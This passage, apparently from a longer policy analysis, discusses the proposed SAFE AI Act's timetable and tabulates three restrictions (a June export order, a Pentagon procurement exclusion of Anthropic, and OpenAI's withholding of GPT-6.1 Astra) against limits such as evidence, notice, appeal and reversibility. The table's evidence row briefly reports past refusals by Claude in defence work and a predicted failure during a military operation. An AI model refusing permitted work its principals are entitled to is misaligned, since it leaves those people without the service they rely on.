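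The SAFE AI Act's timetable makes this more urgent. Hashim and colleagues criticise the 18-month wait for most of its measures because AI is advancing so quickly. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but the safety standards, which would give everyone a shared idea of what is too dangerous, would arrive much later. During the wait, emergency orders would be the bill's main tool for stopping a model, and officials would be tempted to use them for problems that are serious but not emergencies. Congress could put a short time limit on each order issued in that period and allow renewal only if both houses agree.

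It might also start the simplest duties, such as reporting test results, straight away. Congress can write AI bills quickly when it wants to, but passing them takes longer. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that Obernolte and Trahan turned a discussion draft into the first FRONTIER Act in seven weeks.

### Three decisions against the limits

The table below applies these limits to the June export order, the exclusion of Anthropic that the D.C. Circuit upheld, and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Some limits matter more for one measure than another. For example, the lack of an appeal is a large fault in the June order but a small one in OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI withheld its own product. Courts have scrutinized the exclusion far more than the other two measures, but it has no end date and is the only one of the three still restricting someone else's business. "Unknown" means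 the public record does not settle the point.

| Limit | June export order | Procurement exclusion | GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Commerce Secretary, on disputed authority | Defense Secretary, under a 2018 law | OpenAI alone |
| Evidence | Amazon's report; unknown what else officials had | Past refusals by Claude and a dispute over one operation | OpenAI's own tests; no outside tester reported |
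| Notice | Disputed: 90 minutes or several hours | Pentagon skipped the usual 30 days | Announced before the planned release |
| Reasons | None in the letter | Set out in court | Given in a press interview |
| Expiry date | None reported; withdrawn after 18 days | None | None; OpenAI is retraining from the same base model |
| Appeal | Narrow; the only known suit ended without a ruling | Upheld by two votes to one; rehearing request pending in late November | None, and no one had a right to the model |
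| Harm threshold | Unknown; other models had the abilities in Amazon's report | A predicted failure during a military operation | An internal "bar" with no published figure |
| Mildest measure | Probably not; a short pause might have been enough | Disputed | Unknown whether OpenAI considered a limited release |
| Narrow scope | Two models, but every user lost access | Pentagon work only | One unreleased model |
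| Reversible | Access, yes; users' losses, no | Legally, yes; lost business, only partly | Yes |
| No private force | Met | Met | Met |
| No lasting gain in power | Not met; Anthropic made promises about later models | Doubtful; other suppliers may now fear the same label | Unknown how OpenAI uses the model internally |
| Later choices open | Mostly; Commerce reserved the right to reimpose controls | Yes; Congress can amend the law | Yes |
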